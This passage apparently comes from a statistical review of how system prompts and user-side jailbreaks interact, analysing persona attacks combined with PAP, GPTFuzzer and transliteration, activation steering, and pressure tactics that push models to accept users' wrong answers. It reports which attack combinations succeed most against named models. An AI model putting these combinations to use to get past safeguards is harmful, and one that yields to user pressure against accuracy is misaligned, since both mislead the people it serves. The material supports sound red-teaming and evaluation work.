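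The safety gains for GPT-5-Mini are larger, but they come from a different setup, in which the system prompt contained a safety policy. Training reduced unsafe behaviour in that setup from 6.6% to 0.7%. Guo and colleagues hypothesise that the model had become better at resolving the conflict between the policy and the user's request. If they are right, the benefit depends on having a policy that conflicts with the request. Testing the trained model without the policy, and then with a system prompt that encourages harmful detail, would show how far the benefit extends.

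### Evidence from inside models

Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of how the two prompts combine. In *AttentionDefense*, Siska and Sankaran (2025) used attention to the system prompt to detect jailbreaks. They gave Phi-2, a small model without safety training, a short system prompt with a safety instruction, followed by a user prompt. The model generated one token, and they recorded how much attention it gave to each system prompt token in every attention head of the last layer. Each head calculates its own set of attention weights, in parallel with the others. A 20-token system prompt and 32 heads, for example, give 640 numbers. A classifier learned from these numbers to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts.

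The researchers set the detector so that more than 99% of its alarms were correct. At this setting, it caught about three in four jailbreaks, both known ones and new ones that AI agents had written for the test. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.86 on both sets. A classifier that used OpenAI's numerical representations of the prompt's meaning scored 0.85 on the known jailbreaks but only 0.67 on the new ones.

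The method worked less well with Phi-3.5-mini, a safety-trained model. The F1 score fell to 0.62, and the detector missed more than half of the jailbreaks. A safety-trained version of GPT-4 that was simply told to detect jailbreaks scored 0.99 on the known ones and 0.97 on the new ones. AttentionDefense's main advantage as a product is therefore its low cost.

In Phi-2, jailbreaks and ordinary prompts produced different patterns of attention to the system prompt. Siska and Sankaran's explanation is that jailbreaks succeed by drawing the model's attention away from its safety instructions. Their experiment doesn't test this directly, because the classifier labelled prompts, not replies, and they didn't alter the attention to see whether the replies changed. The ordinary prompts were factual questions from a public dataset, which differ from jailbreaks in style as well as purpose, so part of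 the difference in attention may have nothing to do with safety.

The results also depended on the wording of the system prompt. Some safety instructions worked well separately but less well together, and any change to the system prompt requires regenerating the training data. The internal trace of a jailbreak thus varies with the system prompt, as one would expect if the system prompt changes how the model processes the user's words. This doesn't show that the model's replies would also change.

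Balp-Straffon and colleagues went further and changed a model's internal state. They first recorded the state of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token before its reply, and trained a classifier on it to predict which prompt's rule the reply would follow. The classifier reached 97% accuracy, with both outcomes weighted equally. Another classifier, given only the rules and styles in the prompts and which rule was in the system prompt, reached 80%. This suggests that before the model wrote its first word, its state contained information about the outcome beyond these surface features.

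The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to that internal state while the model wrote its replies. In tests on four of the conflicts, the share of coherent replies that obeyed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. This is causal evidence because they changed only the internal state and neither prompt. However, the adjustment that best predicted which of the two outcomes would occur raised the share to only 15.6%. A signal can predict what a model will do without controlling it, so explanations based on attention alone also call for caution.

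Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested the intervention on only one model, and it had almost no effect in two of the eight arrangements of rules they tried. All of the rules concerned matters such as lists, tenses and greetings. They leave open whether the same internal process decides between a safety rule and a harmful request.

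## Measuring interaction with a two-by-two test

A model's internal state can suggest why two prompts interact, but researchers have to measure the size of the interaction from the model's replies. The smallest experiment that does this tests all four combinations of two system prompts and two user prompts. Statisticians call this a two-by-two factorial design. Medical researchers use it to study two treatments in one trial, giving some patients both treatments, some only one and some neither.

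### The four cells

In a jailbreak test, a change to the system prompt and a change to the user prompt take the place of the treatments. Each combination is a cell with its own attack success rate:

| | Baseline user prompt | Changed user prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline system prompt** | p₀₀ (neither part) | p₀₁ (user part only) |
| **Changed system prompt** | p₁₀ (system part only) | p₁₁ (both parts) |

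The interaction is:

I = p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, use this definition for trials with a yes-or-no outcome. The interaction, I, is the rate for the pair minus the additive prediction. It can also be written as (p₁₁ − p₀₁) − (p₁₀ − p₀₀), which is the effect of the system prompt on altered requests minus its effect on plain ones. If the system prompt adds the same number of percentage points in both columns, I is zero.

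Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, report all four cells for several attacks. They put a persona, meaning a description of a character for the model to adopt, in the system prompt and combined it with existing attacks in the user prompt. An automated search had selected the persona for its ability to reduce refusals, using prompts that the researchers kept out of the evaluation. In one test, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, answered the 520 harmful requests in a public set called AdvBench. The user-side attack was PAP, which rewrites a request to make its harmful intent look innocuous. These are the attack success rates:

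| | Plain request | Request rewritten with PAP |
|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | 4.8% | 48.1% |
| **Persona** | 5.0% | 68.1% |

I = 68.1 − 5.0 − 48.1 + 4.8 = +19.8 percentage points

The persona raised the success rate by 0.2 points on plain requests (one request in 520) and by 20.0 points on requests rewritten with PAP. A tester who tried the persona only on plain requests would have called it harmless and predicted a 48.3% success rate for the persona and PAP together.

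### Sampling error

A different sample of requests would give slightly different rates, and the errors of all four cells affect I. If the cells are independent and each has n requests, the standard error of I is:

SE = √{[p₁₁(1 − p₁₁) + p₁₀(1 − p₁₀) + p₀₁(1 − p₀₁) + p₀₀(1 − p₀₀)] / n}

The standard error for the PAP example is 3.3 points, so a 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about 13 to 26 points. Chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to produce an interaction that large.

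The cells aren't independent, because the same 520 requests appear in each. A tester who has the individual verdicts can calculate I for each request, as a whole number from −2 to 2, and then find the standard error of the average. This is usually smaller than the standard error calculated as if the cells were independent, because some of the differences between easy and hard requests cancel out.

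The formula also shows how large a test needs to be. No term in the square brackets can exceed 0.25, so the standard error is at most 1/√n, or 4.4 points for 520 requests and 14 points for 50. When the four rates are similar, estimating I takes about twice as many requests per cell as comparing two cells with the same precision. Walter and Belo note that factorial trials in medicine are also often too small to detect interactions. They cite a review of 44 such trials, of which 82% used the design mainly to reduce the number of participants and 18% mainly to study interactions.

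Testing more requests doesn't remove the error that comes from using a single wording of the system prompt. Park and colleagues measured this error on Llama-2-13B, an open model from 2023. Since plain requests never succeeded in their experiments, the interaction I equaled the change in the attack's success rate. An "agreeable" personality prompt lowered that rate from 14% to 6%, an interaction of −8 points. Across ten paraphrases of the same prompt, the success rate averaged 18.4%, an interaction of +4.4 points. Testing only the original wording would have given the wrong sign for agreeable personas in general.

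### Ceilings and log-odds

Success rates cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large a positive interaction can be. In another of Park and colleagues' tests, an attack on Mistral-7B succeeded 98% of the time without a persona, so adding one could have raised the rate by at most 2 points but lowered it by up to 98. A baseline this high leaves enough room to detect a protective system prompt but almost no room to detect a dangerous one.

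Log-odds have no ceiling. With logit(p) standing for the log-odds of a rate p, the interaction on this scale is:

L = logit(p₁₁) − logit(p₁₀) − logit(p₀₁) + logit(p₀₀)

For GPT-4o-mini and PAP, L = 0.76 + 2.94 + 0.08 − 2.99 = +0.79, so the interaction is still positive. The persona multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by 1.04 on plain requests and by 2.30 on requests rewritten with PAP. The second factor is 2.2 times the first, and 0.79 is the logarithm of that ratio.

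The evidence is weaker on the log-odds scale. The standard error of L is the square root of the sum of 1/[np(1 − p)] over the four cells, which is 0.31. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, and its lower end is much closer to zero, relative to the estimate, than that of the interval in percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the two cells without PAP, which contain only about 25 successes each. A few more or fewer successes would noticeably change the log-odds in those cells, even though the percentages would hardly change.

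Whether an interaction is positive or negative can also depend on the scale. For two changes that each raise a success rate from 5% to 60%, adding the effects in percentage points predicts an impossible 115%, while adding them in log-odds predicts 98%. Pharmacologists often use a third rule, Bliss independence, which *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains with two poisons that attack different organs. If the poisons act independently, the chance of surviving both is the chance of surviving one multiplied by the chance of surviving the other. With an adjustment for the 5% baseline, this rule predicts 83% in the jailbreak example. A measured rate of 90% would be a negative interaction by the first two rules and a positive one by the third.

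Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, cite a study in which smokers had 21.7 times the lung cancer risk of people who neither smoked nor had been exposed to asbestos. Asbestos exposure without smoking multiplied the risk by 10.2, and the two together multiplied it by 43.1. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the effects were additive and 221.3 if they were multiplicative. The observed figure was far below the multiplicative prediction and above the additive one, though the second difference could have been due to chance.

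Berrington de González and Cox suggest that probabilities may be the better scale for public health, because differences in probability translate directly into numbers of people. The same reasoning supports using percentage points to judge how dangerous a deployed model is. An interaction of 19.8 points means about 20 more harmful replies per 100 attacked requests than expected from one-layer tests. Log-odds are more useful for comparing models whose baseline rates differ widely. Since neither scale is correct in every case, a tester should publish all four rates so that readers can calculate the interaction on both scales.

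### Personas tested on other models

Zhang and colleagues also tried their personas on models that had played no part in selecting them. The persona for DeepSeek-V3 came from the search on GPT-4o, and the others came from the search on GPT-4o-mini. These are the results for AdvBench and PAP, with both versions of the interaction calculated from the published rates:

| Model | Neither | Persona | PAP | Both | I (points) | L (log-odds) |
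|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.7% | 4.8% | 54.6% | 71.0% | +15.3 | +0.44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% | 5.6% | 49.3% | 80.5% | +30.2 | +1.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9% | 3.3% | 48.9% | 63.6% | +13.3 | +0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.2% | 9.6% | 59.8% | 80.4% | +11.2 | −3.0 |

The interaction is positive for all four models when measured in percentage points, so it is not limited to the model used to select the persona. In log-odds, the results are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 has almost no interaction on this scale, because the persona multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by nearly the same factor with and without PAP.

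For Qwen2.5-14B, I and L have opposite signs, but the log-odds interaction L depends on a single harmful reply among 520 plain requests. With five such replies instead of one, L would have been about −1.4 instead of −3.0, while I would have stayed almost the same, at +12 points. A log-odds interaction deserves little weight by itself when one cell is nearly empty.

Some interactions appear on every scale. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction qualitative when an effect changes direction, for example when a treatment helps one group and harms another. No rescaling that keeps the rates in the same order can remove it. Zhang and colleagues' data include a case of this kind. In a second search, they selected a persona for GPT-4o-mini by its attack success rate instead of its effect on refusals. The two personas had these success rates on TrustLLM, another public set of prompts:

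| Persona selected by | Without PAP | With PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Low refusal rate | 28.8% | 53.3% |
| High attack success rate | 45.1% | 43.7% |

Without PAP, the second persona's success rate was 16.3 points higher than the first's, but with PAP it was 9.6 points lower. A one-layer test would therefore have ranked the wrong persona first for the combined attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second persona became specialised for use on its own, which is plausible, but they compared only one persona of each kind.

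### Beating both parts

Many studies say that two attacks reinforce each other when the pair succeeds more often than either does alone. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) made this a formal criterion. It took 12 techniques for rewriting a user prompt and tested all 132 ordered pairs on three older models. Most pairs did not meet the criterion.

Few of these pairs met the criterion, even though it is weaker than a positive interaction when each part raises the success rate. If one change raises the rate from 10% to 20%, another raises it from 10% to 30%, and the effects add, the pair reaches 40%, which beats both parts without any interaction. Zhang and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they tested GPT-4o-mini on TrustLLM with Chat-NN, an attack that writes the request in a form of transliterated Arabic. The rates were 22.5% with neither part, 28.8% with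 the persona, 47.4% with Chat-NN and 52.9% with both. Adding the effects measured in one-layer tests gives 53.7%, close to the observed rate for the pair.

Failing the criterion doesn't rule out an interaction either. Suppose a protective system prompt lowers the success rate from 10% to 2% on plain requests but only from 50% to 48% under attack. The pair does worse than the attack alone, yet I is +6 points because the protection shrinks from 8 points to 2 under attack. An attacker can use the criterion to decide whether adding the second part is worthwhile, but a tester needs I to find out whether one-layer tests would have missed something.

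Zhang and colleagues call their combinations synergistic because the personas generally raised the success rates of existing attacks. The two definitions can be compared on their main results, which cover two models, two sets of prompts and four attacks. This table gives I in percentage points:

| User-side attack | GPT-4o-mini, AdvBench | GPT-4o, AdvBench | GPT-4o-mini, TrustLLM | GPT-4o, TrustLLM |
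|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | +15.0 | +3.7 | +8.9 | −10.2 |
| Translit | +25.4 | +23.4 | +1.1 | +9.7 |
| Chat-NN | +27.2 | +25.3 | −0.8 | +5.9 |
| PAP | +19.8 | +15.9 | +2.9 | +2.2 |

Fifteen of the 16 pairs outperform either part alone. Only ten have an interaction that exceeds zero by more than twice its standard error, and seven of those are on AdvBench. On TrustLLM, with 1,200 prompts and a standard error of about 2.7 points, half of the interactions are too small to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that the TrustLLM prompts are already jailbreaks, so even the "neither" cell contains an attack, and GPTFuzzer or PAP adds a second.

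A different team's 2025 study of developer messages, by Zhang and colleagues, also reports gains from pairing the two layers.

### Refusals and harmful replies

When Zhang and colleagues added the persona to plain AdvBench requests, GPT-4o-mini's attack success rate barely changed, but its refusal rate fell from 98.7% to 1.3%. At least 93% of its replies with the persona must have been neither refusals nor harmful. The researchers explain that the model stopped refusing openly but still avoided giving harmful content. A one-layer test would therefore have detected the persona's effect if it counted refusals, but not if it counted only harmful replies.

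Zhang and colleagues think the persona weakened the model's tendency to refuse and so left it more exposed to other attacks. If so, a sharp fall in refusals would be a useful but unreliable warning, even when harmful replies stay rare. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same persona lowered refusals of plain requests only from 99.6% to 87.5%, yet its interaction with PAP was largest on this model, at +30.2 points.

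Refusal rates also cannot fall below 0%. GPT-4o-mini refused 98.7% of requests with neither PAP nor the persona, 59.8% with PAP alone, 1.3% with the persona alone, and 0.8% with both. If the two effects were additive, the rate with both would be 1.3 + 59.8 − 98.7, or −37.6%, which is impossible. The persona alone had already removed nearly every refusal, so adding PAP could barely lower the rate further.

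A third measure casts some doubt on the main result. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini rate the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The average ratings for the PAP test were 1.10 with neither the persona nor PAP, 1.22 with the persona alone, 3.10 with PAP alone and 3.13 with both. The interaction on this measure is −0.09, close to zero. The persona added 20 percentage points to PAP's success rate but almost nothing to the average harmfulness of the replies. For GPT-4o on the same requests, adding the persona to PAP lowered the average rating from 3.30 to 3.14 but raised the success rate from 54.6% to 71.2%.

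The yes-or-no verdicts and the ratings disagree even though GPT-4o-mini gave both, in answer to differently worded questions. The persona may have made many replies just harmful enough to count as unsafe while making others less harmful, or one of the two judgments may be unreliable. Human labels for the individual replies could show which explanation is right. Without them, the +19.8 points are good evidence of an interaction in how often the judge found a reply unsafe, but weak evidence of one in how much harm the replies could do. The two measures agree in direction for GPTFuzzer, an attack built from ready-made prompts, where the interactions on GPT-4o-mini are +15.0 points and +0.31 on the rating.

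### A negative interaction

The clearest negative interaction in the study comes from GPT-4o on TrustLLM with GPTFuzzer:

| | TrustLLM prompt | Prompt combined with GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| **No persona** | 25.7% | 43.1% |
| **Persona** | 33.5% | 40.7% |

I = 40.7 − 33.5 − 43.1 + 25.7 = −10.2 percentage points

Each part raised the success rate when used alone, and the additive prediction for the pair was 50.9%. The measured rate was 40.7%, slightly below the 43.1% for GPTFuzzer alone. The standard error is 2.7 points, and L is also negative, at −0.47, so neither sampling error nor the choice of scale easily explains the shortfall from the prediction. The small drop from GPTFuzzer's rate alone could be chance. The data therefore show that the persona helped GPTFuzzer less than it helped the original prompts, but not that it made GPTFuzzer worse.

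The other two measures again make the result harder to interpret. The persona cut refusals of the GPTFuzzer prompts from 95.4% to 5.4%, which looks like a serious failure of the model's defences, but the interaction in the harmfulness ratings is only −0.06.

Without the persona, the classifier counted 95.4% of the replies to GPTFuzzer as refusals and the judge counted 43.1% as harmful, so at least 38.5% were both. Zhang and colleagues observed that some replies open with a refusal and then give harmful information, but the average rating across all replies in this cell was 1.34 out of 5, so those judged harmful averaged less than 1.8. Many of them probably contained little harmful content. If counting them as harmful inflated GPTFuzzer's success rate without the persona, some or all of the negative interaction could come from the judge.

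### Repeats with ordinary personas

All the models in the persona study date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them. The study's main personas came from an automated search for ones that reduce refusals, so the results apply more to attackers who can write a system prompt than to ordinary developers.

The closest repeat is Park and colleagues' work with ordinary personas, where the jump from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B is an interaction of +56 points. They also found large negative interactions. On Llama-3.1-8B, the "agreeable" personality reduced the success rate of the AutoDAN attack from 54% to 2%, an interaction of −52 points.

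With 50 requests, the standard error of the +56 is about 7 points, so the interaction is clear for that set of requests. It disappeared when Park and colleagues repeated the test with two more public sets of harmful requests. On both, the same type of attack on Llama-2-7B succeeded 0% of the time with every personality prompt and without one. A negative result on Llama-3.1-8B appeared on all three sets, though it was smaller on the two new ones. An "extraverted" personality lowered that attack's success rate from 90% to 38% on the original requests, from 97% to 69% on the second set and from 90% to 60% on the third.

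The zeros for plain requests also leave the log-odds interaction uncertain. If the true rates behind the two zeros were equal, L for the +56 result would be about 4.2. But the true rate could have been 0.1% without the persona and 3% with it, since a 3% rate produces no successes in 50 requests about 22% of the time. L would then be only about 0.8, while the interaction in percentage points would still be +53. For an attack this strong, the conclusion in percentage points is much more reliable than the one in log-odds.

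### Models of 2026

Two studies from 2026 tested much newer models, but neither crossed system prompts with user-side jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 jailbreak components into 1,500 attacks on models that were current in July. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by an expert, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

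Combined attacks therefore still work on some recent models, but these counts don't measure interaction. Suppose two components each raise a success rate from 20% to 50% and together raise it to 80%. Their effects add exactly, but only the pair passes the 75% threshold, so a count of universal attacks makes the danger seem to come only from combining them.

Timm and colleagues report each component's "marginal lift", the average success rate of random attacks that include it minus the average for those that don't. Because this averages over many combinations, a component that raises the success rate by 20 points in half of them and lowers it by 20 in the other half would have a lift of zero. They also sent each attack as a single user message, so their results cannot separate the system prompt's effects from the user prompt's.

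*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) combined 72 system prompts with safe and unsafe requests and tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The system prompts covered eight kinds of instruction, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. The study measured refusal, and its user prompts contained no added jailbreaks.

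Their main measure comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and FA the share of safe requests that it refuses. With z as the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve, the measure is:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones more cleanly. If a new system prompt changes d′, it affects refusals of unsafe and safe requests differently, so the change in d′ is a two-by-two interaction on the z scale. The criterion c is minus the average of z(H) and z(FA), and a lower c means the model refuses more readily overall.

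Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts changed c much more than d′. The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.553 with prompts that stressed direct answers, and all 13 models showed a difference in this direction. The clearest difference in average d′ was between direct-answer prompts (2.46) and prompts that told the model to rely on evidence (2.25). System prompts mostly changed how willing models were to refuse requests of every type, so the interaction between system prompt and type of request was fairly small on this scale.

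Refusal rates can show an interaction in percentage points even when the interaction on the z scale is zero. With d′ fixed at 2.4, lowering c from 0.553 to 0.302 raises refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82% and refusals of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. The first increase is nearly 5 points larger than the second.

The evidence is also weaker for the newest models. The ten open-weight models were tested on 850 requests under each system prompt, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested on only 28 to 30. Repeating those few requests under many system prompts improves the estimate for those requests, but provides little evidence of how the models would treat others.

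## Experiments that vary many prompt features at once

Prompts can differ in more ways than a two-by-two test covers. A user can flatter, threaten and insist in the same message, and a system prompt can set a goal as well as a tone. An experiment that switches several features on and off independently can estimate each one's effect and the interactions between them. In one such experiment, the same user pressure reduced a model's accuracy far more under one system prompt than under another.

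### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of the chosen features' settings. The features are called factors, and their settings are called levels. Multiplying the factors' numbers of levels gives the number of combinations, so three factors with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) used this design to study how output format, persona and urgency affected the code that models wrote.

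In *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), An, Song and colleagues applied the method to both system and user prompts. One factor was the system prompt, which told the model either to put accuracy first, even when that meant disagreeing, or to make the user feel satisfied and agreed with. The other four were pressure tactics, each a short passage that was either placed before the question in the user prompt or left out. "Directive control" demands obedience, "personal derogation" suggests that an unwelcome answer would prove the model incapable, and "conditional approval" offers trust and continued use in return for compliance. "Reality denial" tells the model to accept the user's description of reality and leave out any facts that contradict it. Each of the five factors had two settings, giving 32 combinations.

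The questions came from MMLU and CMMLU, two exam-style tests in English and Chinese with about 30,000 multiple-choice items in total. An and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max and three smaller, open Qwen3 models. They measured how often a model chose the correct option and how often it chose a wrong option the user had suggested. Neither measure concerns harmful content, so the results show how system and user prompts combine to affect honesty but provide no direct evidence about jailbreaks.

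Testing one change at a time would take only six combinations, but in the full design each tactic is present in 16 combinations and absent from the other 16, so every reply helps estimate every effect.

### Reading the regression

A list of 32 success rates is hard to interpret, so An and colleagues summarised theirs with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a sum of terms:

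logit(p) = b₀ + b_S·S + b₁D₁ + b₂D₂ + b₃D₃ + b₄D₄ + S × (c₁D₁ + c₂D₂ + c₃D₃ + c₄D₄)

p is the chance of a correct answer. S is −1 for the truth-seeking system prompt and +1 for the user-pleasing one, and each D is −1 if its tactic is absent and +1 if present. The b terms are main effects, meaning effects averaged over the settings of the other factors. The c terms are the interactions between the system prompt and each tactic.

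For Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, the coefficients for reality denial are b₄ = −0.6660 and c₄ = −0.2367. Adding the tactic moves D₄ from −1 to +1, a change of 2, so the log-odds change by 2 × (b₄ + c₄S):

Truth-seeking: 2 × (−0.6660 + 0.2367) = −0.859, and e^(−0.859) ≈ 0.42

User-pleasing: 2 × (−0.6660 − 0.2367) = −1.805, and e^(−1.805) ≈ 0.16

Reality denial multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 0.42 under the truth-seeking system prompt and by about 0.16 under the user-pleasing one.

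Converting these odds into percentages requires a starting rate, and the published tables omit b₀. Suppose the model answers 80% of questions correctly with the truth-seeking prompt and no reality denial. The coefficient for the system prompt is −1.1536, which gives these rates when the other three tactics are set to their midpoint:

| | No reality denial | Reality denial |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth-seeking system prompt** | 80% (assumed) | 63% |
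| **User-pleasing system prompt** | 39% | 10% |

Testing one layer at a time and adding the effects would give a prediction of 39 + 63 − 80 = 22% correct answers for the bottom-right cell, more than twice the regression's prediction.

The size of a coefficient depends on how researchers code the factors. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical methods, compares coding with −1 and +1 to coding with 0 and 1. If 0 stands for the truth-seeking prompt and for an absent tactic, the coefficient for reality denial on Qwen3-8B becomes −0.859, which is the tactic's effect under the truth-seeking prompt only. The interaction coefficient becomes −0.947, four times as large as before, although the data and predicted rates do not change.

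That −0.947 is the log-odds interaction L from the two-by-two test. The persona and PAP had an L of +0.79 on GPT-4o-mini, so the −0.2367 coefficient, though it looks small, describes an interaction of similar strength. Comparing coefficients from different studies therefore requires checking how each study coded its variables.

Anyone interpreting the regression also needs to check which interactions it includes. A full description of 32 combinations takes 32 terms, and An and colleagues used ten. They left out interactions between tactics, so they assumed that the effects of tactics in the same user prompt add on the log-odds scale. Under that assumption, all four tactics together multiply Qwen3-8B's odds of a correct answer by 0.33 with the truth-seeking prompt and by 0.03 with the user-pleasing one. The experiment tested both combinations, so the raw rates could be used to check these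 predictions.

*Compound Prompt Constraints* has a related problem. It defines a three-way interaction as the score for the full combination minus the baseline and the three separate effects, so the result also includes any interactions between just two factors. If persona and urgency together lower a score by 10 points more than the sum of their separate effects, whatever the format, the formula gives −10 even though the three factors have no joint interaction. In a true three-way interaction, the interaction between two factors depends on the third.

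### Additive and interacting models

The same calculation for the other models gives very different patterns. This table shows how much reality denial multiplies the odds that a model gives in to the user's wrong suggestion, calculated from the published coefficients:

| Model | Truth-seeking prompt | User-pleasing prompt | Interaction significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.3 | 3.8 | No |
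| Qwen3-14B | 2.6 | 4.5 | No |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.5 | 3.7 | No |
| GPT-5 | 184 | 64 | No |
| Qwen3-Max | 5.1 | 0.53 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6 | 0.42 | Yes (p < 0.001) |

For Qwen3-32B, the tactic has about the same effect under both system prompts. An and colleagues describe the three open models as near-additive on this measure because none of their twelve interaction coefficients is statistically significant. The evidence for additivity is weaker for the 14B and 8B models, because the tactic's estimated effect on each differs by a factor of about 1.7 between system prompts, and a larger sample might show that this difference is real.

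Reality denial is estimated to make Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max more likely to give in under the truth-seeking system prompt and less likely under the user-pleasing one. The increase is clearer than the decrease. Because the effect changes direction, this is a qualitative interaction and can't come from the choice of scale. Averaged over both system prompts, reality denial multiplies Gemini's odds of giving in by only 1.2, which is not significantly different from no effect. A tester who looked only at this main effect could conclude that the tactic has no effect on Gemini.

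An and colleagues suggest that some models have implicit moderation that makes them comply less when prompts are manipulative. For example, the models might detect manipulation when both prompts push for agreement. The experiment did not test this explanation.

A main effect can also lead to the wrong explanation. Directive control raised Qwen3-Max's accuracy on average, but the coefficients show a gain only under the user-pleasing system prompt. The tactic multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 under that prompt and by 0.9 under the truth-seeking one. An and colleagues think that firm instructions may make a model follow the task more strictly, but that should have helped under both prompts. The demand for obedience may instead have partly displaced the instruction to please the user.

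Whether prompt features interact also depends on the outcome measured. In Qwen3-8B, their effects on how often the model gives in look nearly additive, but reality denial and the system prompt clearly interact in their effect on accuracy. Neither result describes the model in general, and its harmful replies could show a different interaction.

### Many replies to the same question

Each question appears under many of the 32 prompts, so An and colleagues clustered the standard errors by question. This method adds up each question's deviations from the regression's predictions and measures how much the totals vary between questions. It treats questions, rather than replies, as independent and leaves the coefficients unchanged.

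Jailbreak success can vary much more between prompts than between participants. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) fitted a mixed model, which gives each prompt and each participant a separate baseline for jailbreak success. The standard deviation of the baselines was 1.92 in log-odds for prompts and 0.66 for participants. A prompt one standard deviation above average had about 6.8 times the odds of success of an average prompt, and the equivalent figure for participants was about 1.9.

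Ignoring the clusters can make the uncertainty look too small or too large. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which gave models the same requests in six languages and under several cues, warns that treating the replies as independent would understate the standard errors. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found the opposite in a comparison of two ways of running the same models. The 95% interval for a difference of −0.8 percentage points ran from −1.7 to +0.2 when replies were treated as independent, and from −1.2 to −0.2 after accounting for repeated questions. As in the two-by-two test, the difficulty of shared questions largely cancels out of a difference, but it adds uncertainty to an average rate.

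The significance levels in An and colleagues' tables suggest that their regressions used far fewer than 30,000 questions. Asking every question under all 32 combinations would give 960,000 replies per model. Unless accuracy was close to 0% or 100%, the standard error of a coefficient would then be about 0.003 if replies were independent, and below 0.02 even with the strongest possible clustering. But An and colleagues report a coefficient of −0.1021 for Qwen3-8B as significant only at the 5% level, which implies a standard error of 0.04 to 0.05. The main interaction for Qwen3-8B is still clear (p < 0.001), but the results are less precise than the size of the question pool suggests.

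Clustering by item also can't correct for the choice of wording, because the user-pleasing system prompt was a single paragraph and each tactic had one fixed text. Park and colleagues found, using ten paraphrases of a persona, that a different wording can even reverse an interaction. The results are therefore more certain for these texts than for user-pleasing system prompts in general.

### Choosing the factors and levels

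Testing a factor at only two levels can hide an effect that changes direction between them. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied the instructions given to an AI agent that writes attacks. They combined five instruction templates from real exercises, three kinds of harm and three levels of detail about the harm into 45 sets of instructions. They sent 100 attacks from each set to each of five models, for 22,500 attacks. The least and most detailed descriptions both led to higher success rates than the middle level. With only the two extremes, the level of detail might have seemed to make little difference.

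Some of the study's other findings are less certain, because a factorial design can separate the effects only of factors that vary independently. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Feffer and colleagues recorded which instructions had these features but did not add or remove each one separately. All 45 sets of instructions came from the same five templates, so another difference between the templates could explain the results. The experiment also did not vary the target's system prompt and user prompt as separate factors, so it doesn't measure the interaction between them.

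Features that an experiment holds fixed can also affect its results. An and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and say that their method does not yet cover open-ended tasks. Gringras compared the two formats on 70 questions that test whether a model resists agreeing with the user's opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted in 42.1% of multiple-choice replies and 75.0% of open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 resisted in 57.1% and 60.0%. The format therefore changed which model scored higher. Part of the difference between formats could come from the scoring, since a program marked the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones.

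### Chained changes to the user prompt

Factorial methods can also cross two changes within one layer. Bugnot and colleagues combined their 12 rewriting techniques into 132 ordered pairs, in which the second technique rewrote the output of the first. They applied every pair to 520 harmful requests and tested the results on DeepSeek's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. They treated the two orders of each pair separately because order can affect the result. For example, paraphrasing an encrypted message may destroy the encryption, while encrypting a paraphrase leaves both changes in place.

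To check for this problem, the researchers counted a rewritten request as complete if the final text still showed both techniques. A language model checked for each technique separately, with an average accuracy of 91.67% on 266 prompts that the researchers labelled by hand. Many pairs that began with obfuscation, which disguises words with stray characters, had no complete requests. Pairs involving false claims meant to mislead the model averaged about 420 complete requests out of 520. The researchers then dropped every pair whose count was below the median for the target model.

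The second measure, validity, requires a pair of techniques to succeed more often than either technique alone. A reply counted as a success only if it was unsafe and did what the original request asked. A fictional scenario alone succeeded 63.1% of the time on DeepSeek and 46.6% on GPT-4 Turbo, far above the averages for all 12 techniques of 11.9% and 7.0%. Adding the scenario to a weak technique usually improved on that technique but did worse than the scenario alone. These pairs fail the validity test, but would look successful if compared only with the weaker technique.

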